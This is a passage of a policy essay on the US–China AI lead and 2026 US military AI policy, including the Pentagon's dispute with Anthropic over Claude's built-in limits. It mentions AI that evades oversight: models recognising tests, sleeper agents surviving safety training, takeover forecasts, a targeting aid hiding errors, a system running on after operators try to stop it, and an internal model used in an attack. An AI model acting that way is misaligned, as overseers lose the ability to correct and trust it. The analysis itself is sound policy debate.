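A follower close behind has less to copy, so the third column is probably more accurate for large cuts. Even on the more pessimistic assumption, American developers could give up half their computing power and keep a lead of about three months. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such restrictions would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

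A freeze would be harsher than a cut, since the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would keep falling as China added chips. If China's computing power doubled every year while America's stood still, the part of the lead that comes from computing power would shrink by another three months or so each year.

Washington can also offset an American cut in computing power by reducing China's supply. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites the institute's estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. If China lost a quarter of its computing power and American developers gave up a quarter of theirs, the ratio would still be 16.

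The effect of a limit on using AI for research is harder to estimate. It slows research little while people do most of the work, but the slowdown grows as models become able to do a larger share. It is also the limit most directly relevant to the danger of misaligned agents building their own successors.

### Later releases

Holding finished models back for longer delays what China can copy, so it may cost no lead at all.

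Suppose an American company releases a model two months after finishing it, and Chinese developers, helped by copying, match it seven months after its release. That puts them nine months behind. Without copying, they would have matched it 13 months after it was finished. Now suppose the company waits another six months before release. Chinese developers can't start copying until month eight and would need until month 15 to match the model that way, so they match it sooner on their own, in month 13. The delay increases the true gap from nine months to 13, but the gap the public sees, between the American release and the Chinese match, shrinks from seven months to five.

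In practice, Chinese developers would keep copying older American models, so the true gap would grow by less than this. ChinaTalk says only that delays would probably sustain the gap and might widen it. But the example shows why a delay could look very bad in the rankings even if the United States held or improved its position.

American companies would still lose sales. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than its American competitors, according to Axios, and customers could run it on their own computers. Some would not wait six months for something better. On the numbers above, a Chinese model of equal ability would reach the market first if the extra delay were more than 11 months. Lost revenue would also mean fewer chips later. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones.

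Delaying release does little to prevent loss of control, which is its bigger weakness. It gives testers more time and keeps dangerous skills away from criminals, but it doesn't restrain internal models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. So the kind of slowdown that gives up the least of the American lead also protects least against the danger that the launch-pad argument is about.

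### If China can no longer copy

Chinese labs may soon gain less from copying American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and watch for users who try to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, now collect 90 to 99 percent less, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. But Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' questions and the model's answers as training data. The steps a model takes while programming also remain visible, and ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most in programming.

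If the defenses hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But a follower who works alone, unlike one who copies, doesn't have to slow down when the leader does, so the United States would lose its larger lead faster whenever it slowed. That tradeoff is still worthwhile for a halt of a few months, since even a six-month stop would leave a lead of about seven months. It might not be for a slowdown of several years.

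Chinese developers could also gain from having to work on their own. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden the company's AI division to distill other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one report attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Zhang believes copying can narrow the gap but rarely lets a company close it and pull ahead. An American crackdown on distillation pushes his competitors to stop copying too.

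Whether Chinese companies can get far depends on chips. Since 19 November, foreign data centers have needed an American license to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to them. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) may not release its next flagship model until 2027. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of six months. The venture capitalist Bob Chen, quoted in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), says that in the short term the chip rules and the defenses against copying together amount to a "total lockdown".

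China's largest technology companies are better placed. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and Alibaba is training its next models on its own chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Memory is one bottleneck, since only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used memory from China. For the next year or so, an American slowdown would probably shrink the American lead less than it would have in 2025. After that, the effect is very hard to predict.

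### If AI speeds up its own research

These estimates all assume that future progress will resemble past progress. In the autumn of 2026, METR published a report on how much AI accelerates AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz described the reactions in *AI #194*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027, and Paul Christiano sees a "material risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz takes these forecasts seriously but thinks people have revised their expectations too far, and he advises readers to be ready for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

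Suppose research runs five times as fast once AI can do most of it. A country that reaches this point seven months before its rival would make as much progress in those months as it would have made in almost three years at the old speed. This is the best argument for the view that a few months could decide the race. It also means a slowdown just before that point would set a country back far more than one of the same length a year or two earlier.

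But the developers would also have to check three years' worth of work in seven months. They would therefore need time most when their lead is most valuable, and a leader who refuses to slow down at that point is relying on having already solved alignment.

### Spending a lead on alignment

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a two-year lead could give up some of it at the critical stage to get safety right, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin to do so. On this view, a country should move fast now so that it can be careful later, and both camps in this dispute can support moving fast now.

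Scott Alexander defended a related position in *Against SURA* in October 2026. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the demand that AI companies, their employees and whole countries stop regardless of what their rivals do. Mowshowitz, who disagrees, summarizes the argument in a reply on his blog, thezvi. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts that it will happen, so he thinks a large share of the good outcomes would come from Plan C, which covers everything else. He argues that Plan C becomes much less likely to work if the people and companies that care most about alignment drop out.

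Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may never come and that people must prepare for that, but he disputes the claim that stopping alone always makes things worse. He thinks people who resign publicly and say why help bring about a pause, and that reasonable steps like this may even improve the chances of Plan C. He also rejects the excuse that building something that might kill everyone is fine because somebody else would build it anyway.

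Much of the dispute is about how much a developer can do with a few months. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it wild to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to 12 months. Alexander gives a really good version of the plan more than a 90 percent chance of success. He started from his overall estimate of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and somewhat more than halved it, because the plan assumes a better-run world than he expects. His adjustment is a guess about how much good management helps and doesn't include an estimate of how long alignment takes.

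Habryka's range fits the evidence on the lead fairly well. If the lead is nine months and a cautious government wants to keep three in reserve, developers have six months for alignment. That might be plenty for failures they can measure, because Anthropic's automated researchers found useful fixes for such failures within hours. For failures that the tests miss, nobody knows how to tell when the work is finished. Mowshowitz thinks the plan could work, but that the companies would quite possibly carry it out badly.

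The United States may be nine months ahead of China, but no American company is close to nine months ahead of its American rivals. If Anthropic stopped for six months to work on alignment, OpenAI or Google would pass it long before Moonshot did. The United States can use its lead for alignment only if its leading companies slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them. The whole plan therefore depends on the coordination Amodei calls for, and nothing like it exists yet.

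American developers can extend their lead by moving faster, but part of the gain goes to the followers who copy them. If copying always closes half of the gap, two extra months of American progress add only one month to the lead. Moving faster also brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to study each generation of models. Holding China back with chip controls and defenses against copying has neither drawback. "Speed now, care later" is therefore a weaker argument for American haste than it seems, and a better argument for export controls.

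Finally, using the lead for safety requires someone willing to stop, and a government that always wants a larger lead will never use any of it. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes using the full American lead for safety as the optimistic alternative to an international halt, which seems accurate.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

If China is not trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can, an American slowdown is much less risky. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) reports that American investors are paying for ever larger models, while Chinese policy favors self-sufficiency in chips, lower costs and AI in physical machines. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the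 idea that China will win if America slows down "complete BS."

Some Chinese companies are racing. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long." But American progress gives Chinese developers their goals as well as their training data. According to AI Under Heaven, ChatGPT persuaded DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to bet on language models when his company was also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

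Chinese officials talk about safety much as the Center for AI Policy does. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver won't dare to accelerate unless he is sure of the brakes. He was arguing that safety makes speed possible, and he presumably wanted both. The speech shows that the Chinese government considers this argument respectable, but a speech to foreign business leaders is weak evidence of what the government would give up for safety.

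American proposals to slow down have met with suspicion in China. Telecom analyst Ma Jihua says that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running," according to a Sputnik report quoting the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. He has a point, since Amodei's essay asks for both a slower pace at home and tighter controls on China. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese scholars expect any American slowdown to come with measures that force China to slow down too, and that they see little hope of an agreement on principles. The two governments did announce a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Reuters reported that they did not fully agree on what to call it, with Washington speaking of "super intelligence" and Beijing of AI.

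A shortage of chips may also partly explain China's restraint. A government that can't train the largest models has reason to talk about applications and safety, and could change its mind when its chip factories catch up. Rendall and colleagues worry that the United States could push China to race before then. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. A Chinese leader who believes this has to race, even if he would rather not. An American slowdown would make that belief less likely, unless Chinese leaders saw it as another way to keep China behind.

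The Chinese government may soon have to show how much risk it will accept. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* expects a Chinese company to build a model that can hack as well as Claude Mythos, and Tang predicted one before the end of 2026. The government could then license such models, restrict access to them, or let companies release them freely, as companies have done with most of their best models so far. If it held one back even though this hurt Chinese companies, Americans would have better evidence than any speech that China is willing to slow down too.

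## Speed and alignment in American military policy in 2026

The American government has partly stated in writing how much AI risk it will accept for the sake of speed. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration now calls the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the armed forces which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Pentagon then shut out one of the best American models, largely because it kept to its developer's limits. Five months after Hegseth signed the strategy, President Trump ordered that all AI used for national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

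### What Hegseth ordered in January

The memorandum from the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future." Hegseth wants to speed up almost every step between a company's laboratory and a soldier. He tells the department's chief digital and AI officer to arrange with vendors for the newest models to be usable within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. The officer must also measure how fast seven leading projects deploy their systems and report the results monthly. One of these projects gives three million staff access to commercial models. Another develops agents that help with tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution," the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

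Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. By early July, new contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use," so vendors could no longer forbid legal uses.

Hegseth never defines alignment. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses the word only to mean agreement with policy, as when he wants existing guidance to align with his directives. His ranking can be read in at least three ways.

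He most likely means that a system may not reliably do what its operators intend, since he is discussing how to field AI and learn quickly from it, and is weighing one practical risk against another. On this reading he accepts some misbehavior but doesn't indicate how much. Imperfect alignment could describe a supply program that always orders slightly too much fuel or a targeting aid that hides its own errors.

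Hegseth could also mean a mismatch of values. Later in the memorandum, under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism," he rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies may limit lawful military applications. Developers often describe the training that makes a model refuse requests as alignment, so the sentence might mean that the armed forces shouldn't wait for a model whose values everyone likes. Finally, he could mean disagreement between offices, since officials call offices aligned when they agree on a plan, and he complains about slow approvals. The sentence would then have nothing to do with how AI behaves, but that would be an odd way to use the word in a strategy about AI models.

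The difference matters to an officer who has found a fault in a new system and must decide whether to field it. Under the first reading, Hegseth has told the officer to lean towards fielding it, but under the other two he has given no guidance on faults.

### The case for putting speed first

Most military AI today is a tool that people command. The US military has confirmed that it uses advanced AI in the Iran conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If an officer checks every suggested target before anyone fires, a bad suggestion the officer notices only wastes some time.

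Using AI also reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. Hegseth wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days, and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Software companies do this, and it works well for ordinary mistakes.

The third argument is that armies have always had to accept some unreliable equipment because having no equipment is worse. Defense against drones is the clearest example, since a base can lose people to a cheap drone while it waits for its jammers to be approved. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says that "speed defines victory in the AI era," as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

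Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drone defense would save four lives a month, and that three more months of testing would find a fault that would otherwise kill five people. Waiting would save those five people but lose the 12 the defense would have saved, so the commander should field the system now. If the fault would kill 50 people, the commander should wait. Hegseth's ranking is right only in the first case, so it can't serve as a rule for all systems.

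Hegseth has also issued a more careful version. In a memorandum of 28 September on counter-drone systems, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Officials may grant interim approval when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. The memo keeps the tests but removes duplicated work, since the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

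### Testing as a "blocker"

Hegseth's January memorandum is less careful and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring.

Suppose a commander tells a planning aid to keep trucks off a damaged bridge until engineers have inspected it. The aid treats the order as a preference, so when the other roads fill up, it sends a convoy over the bridge. The unit loses the convoy, and the enemy benefits without having attacked. This is a small version of the launch-pad argument, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Testers could have found the fault before deployment by giving the aid the same order in 50 different situations and checking the routes.

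Correcting errors in use also works only for errors that someone notices. An officer who approves a plausible list of targets every few minutes may never learn that one entry was wrong. If funding depends partly on usage, a system that its users trust will do well whether or not it deserves that trust. The 30-day target leaves testers little time to find subtler faults. It would have put GPT-6 Astra into military use by about 3 October, even though the model often recognized when it was being tested.

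KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not in line with the department's own 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

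The last answer hurts the case for speed most, because a plan to correct errors in use depends on someone watching for them. But the sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. Hegseth's memorandum may not have caused the gaps. By February, a few weeks after he signed it, the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions. The GAO expects the Pentagon to leave the rest empty.

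Other parts of the department have kept their standards. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September and requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and test it about as rigorously as code written by people. A human must approve any change that affects safety or security. The chief information officer who issued the rules presents AI as a way to deliver software faster, so at least one senior official doesn't think moving fast requires less checking.

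### Trump's memorandum of June

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces and replaces a Biden memorandum on the same subject. He tells them to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that every system they adopt has four properties:

| Property | Trump's definition, shortened | A fault it should exclude |
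|---|---|---|
| **Reliability** | The system performs as required under given conditions | A targeting aid crashes in ordinary use |
| **Robustness** | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for | It works in the desert and fails in snow |
| **Steerability** | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives" | It pursues a high score instead of the mission |
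| **Controllability** | People can monitor it and take corrective action | It keeps running after its operators try to stop it |

Steerability comes closest to alignment, but it is a weaker requirement. People can shape a system's behavior and still be wrong about the result, as researchers found when they tried to train away the hidden behavior of "sleeper agents". Controllability covers that case if monitoring detects the problem. The definition of steerability also does not specify who sets the system's objectives.

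Trump also requires rigorous testing, and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for it. He wants a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money, and tells agencies to prioritize research on the four properties.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contains two separate assessments that bear on whether the memo reverses Hegseth's ranking. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the administration now treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements instead of trading one for the other. In practice, he writes, a system must be secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs, and easy to cut off as soon as it goes wrong. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees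 more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

Others read the same text as moving in the opposite direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service.

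Nguyen is right about the wording. Hegseth treated testing as a blocker in January, but Trump made it a duty in June and also told agencies to bring their policies into line with his. Yet Trump wants agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay," and he doesn't say what should happen if a model is due in 30 days and the testers need 60. Speed and alignment really conflict in that case, and only Hegseth's sentence settles it, so the June memorandum corrects the January one but doesn't overrule it.

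Enforcement is also weak. The Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own testing rules, which determine what "rigorous" means in practice, though it presumably can't waive an order from the president. Trump's memorandum gives no one outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

### What the Pentagon has done since

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change how the United States uses AI in war (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Officials were still revising the directive in late September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of *Washington Post* reporting by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No revised version appears to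 be public. Tan (2026) finds in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which may explain the delay.

Meanwhile, the same newspaper reports, hundreds of delegates met in Geneva in early September to negotiate a UN text on autonomous weapons. On the last day the American and Russian delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours. The negotiators removed requirements that such weapons work predictably and safely and that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. These requirements are close to what Trump demands of American systems and to what the military says it already does. A government can want its own weapons to meet such requirements and still refuse to let a treaty impose them. But refusing makes it easier to later withdraw the assurance that humans make the final decisions.

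Work on fielding weapons has moved faster. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines for the new command.

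The Pentagon is organizing a command for autonomous warfare before it has published its updated rules for autonomous weapons. Some of the work on testing may be classified, so the lack of public information about it is only weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

### Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but not the one to surveillance.

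After negotiations failed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, in actions taken on 27 February and 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

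In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She called the government's record "slim" and found no "articulable basis to believe" that Anthropic would sabotage its model, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

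The appeals court's reasoning bears on alignment because Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude, and they had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage." Katsas also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

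Aschenbrenner expected officials to refuse a model because they could not be sure its developer had aligned it. In this case, the Pentagon had difficulty partly because Anthropic had succeeded in aligning its model. A model that ignored Anthropic's training would have been less of an obstacle on these two points.

At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could also justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But unpredictability alone would count against every vendor's models, and the Pentagon later signed up eight companies.

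Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Her distinction also makes practical sense, because an army can plan around a known limit, as it does around a missile's range, but not around a hidden fault. But the distinction is weaker if nobody can tell in advance which orders will trigger the limit, and the dispute over the overseas operation suggests that this was a real problem.

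### The developer, the commander or the law

A system can't do what both its developer and its operator intend when the two want different things. Adding the law makes three possible authorities, and a system loyal to one of them can look misaligned to the others:

| The order | A system that follows its developer | A system that follows its commander | A system that follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
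| **Lawful, but the developer forbids it** | Refuses | Obeys | Obeys |
| **Unlawful, and the developer forbids it** | Refuses | Obeys | Refuses |
| **Unlawful, but the developer has no rule against it** | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses |

There is a good case for leaving military decisions to the commander in chief, because voters can remove a president who wages war badly but not a company's directors. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief on the government's side in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations." Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made much the same argument in a post quoted by MeriTalk, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company."

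Anthropic's answer is strongest on autonomous weapons, because a developer may know better than its customer where a product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can forbid pilots to fly above a certain speed without claiming a share in commanding the air force. The comparison doesn't fit surveillance, where Anthropic objected to the purpose rather than the product's reliability.

Under an "any lawful use" standard, somebody still has to decide what is lawful before the system acts, and a court ruling may come months afterwards. If the system accepts whatever the department's lawyers tell it, it follows the commander. If it makes its own judgment, it can refuse an order that the commander believes to be legal, which is the problem the Pentagon had with Claude. Nguyen asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should draw the line, and concludes that the June memorandum leaves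 this open. He favors Congress, which would at least give developers and commanders the same text to train and plan for.

Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The approval requirement is understandable, because an army can't rely on a system that its vendor can switch off in the middle of a battle. But it also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault in a fielded model needs permission to repair it. A day's delay would do little harm, but if approval takes weeks, soldiers will go on using a model that its maker considers unsafe.

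### What the ban shows about the January ranking

Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the newest and best models, yet he excluded Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing Anthropic's talent and technology. If speed always came first, Hegseth should have accepted Claude with its two limits and used another vendor's model for the tasks they ruled out.

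One explanation is that Hegseth cares a great deal about a system's alignment with the Pentagon. On this view, he gave up some capability because he did not trust a model to do what its commander wanted. People who call alignment a precondition would advise the same. Judge Lin's explanation is that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The Pentagon's conduct gives her view some support. As Anthropic pointed out in court, the department barred its contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. Because other vendors were available, Hegseth also gave up less than he would have if only one company had a usable model.

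Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, so a competitor that wants military contracts now has good reason to make its model obey commanders and to avoid setting firm limits of its own. This requires some of the same research as alignment, since it takes skill to make a model follow anyone's instructions reliably. But a perfectly obedient model offers no protection against a commander's reckless or illegal orders.

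### The accord of 29 September

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic's representative joined Trump at the White House to sign an accord on superintelligence. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed too. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

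He called the accord "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A signatory that breaks its word risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which Anthropic's experience shows can be expensive. Illinois will be able to fine a company that skips its yearly audit, but the accord has no fine for a company that skips an audit because a rival is about to release a better model.

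The accord also can't change the Pentagon's terms for buying AI. A company that has accepted "any lawful use" in a contract remains bound by it, even if its own auditor or board concludes that the model isn't ready for a particular weapon.
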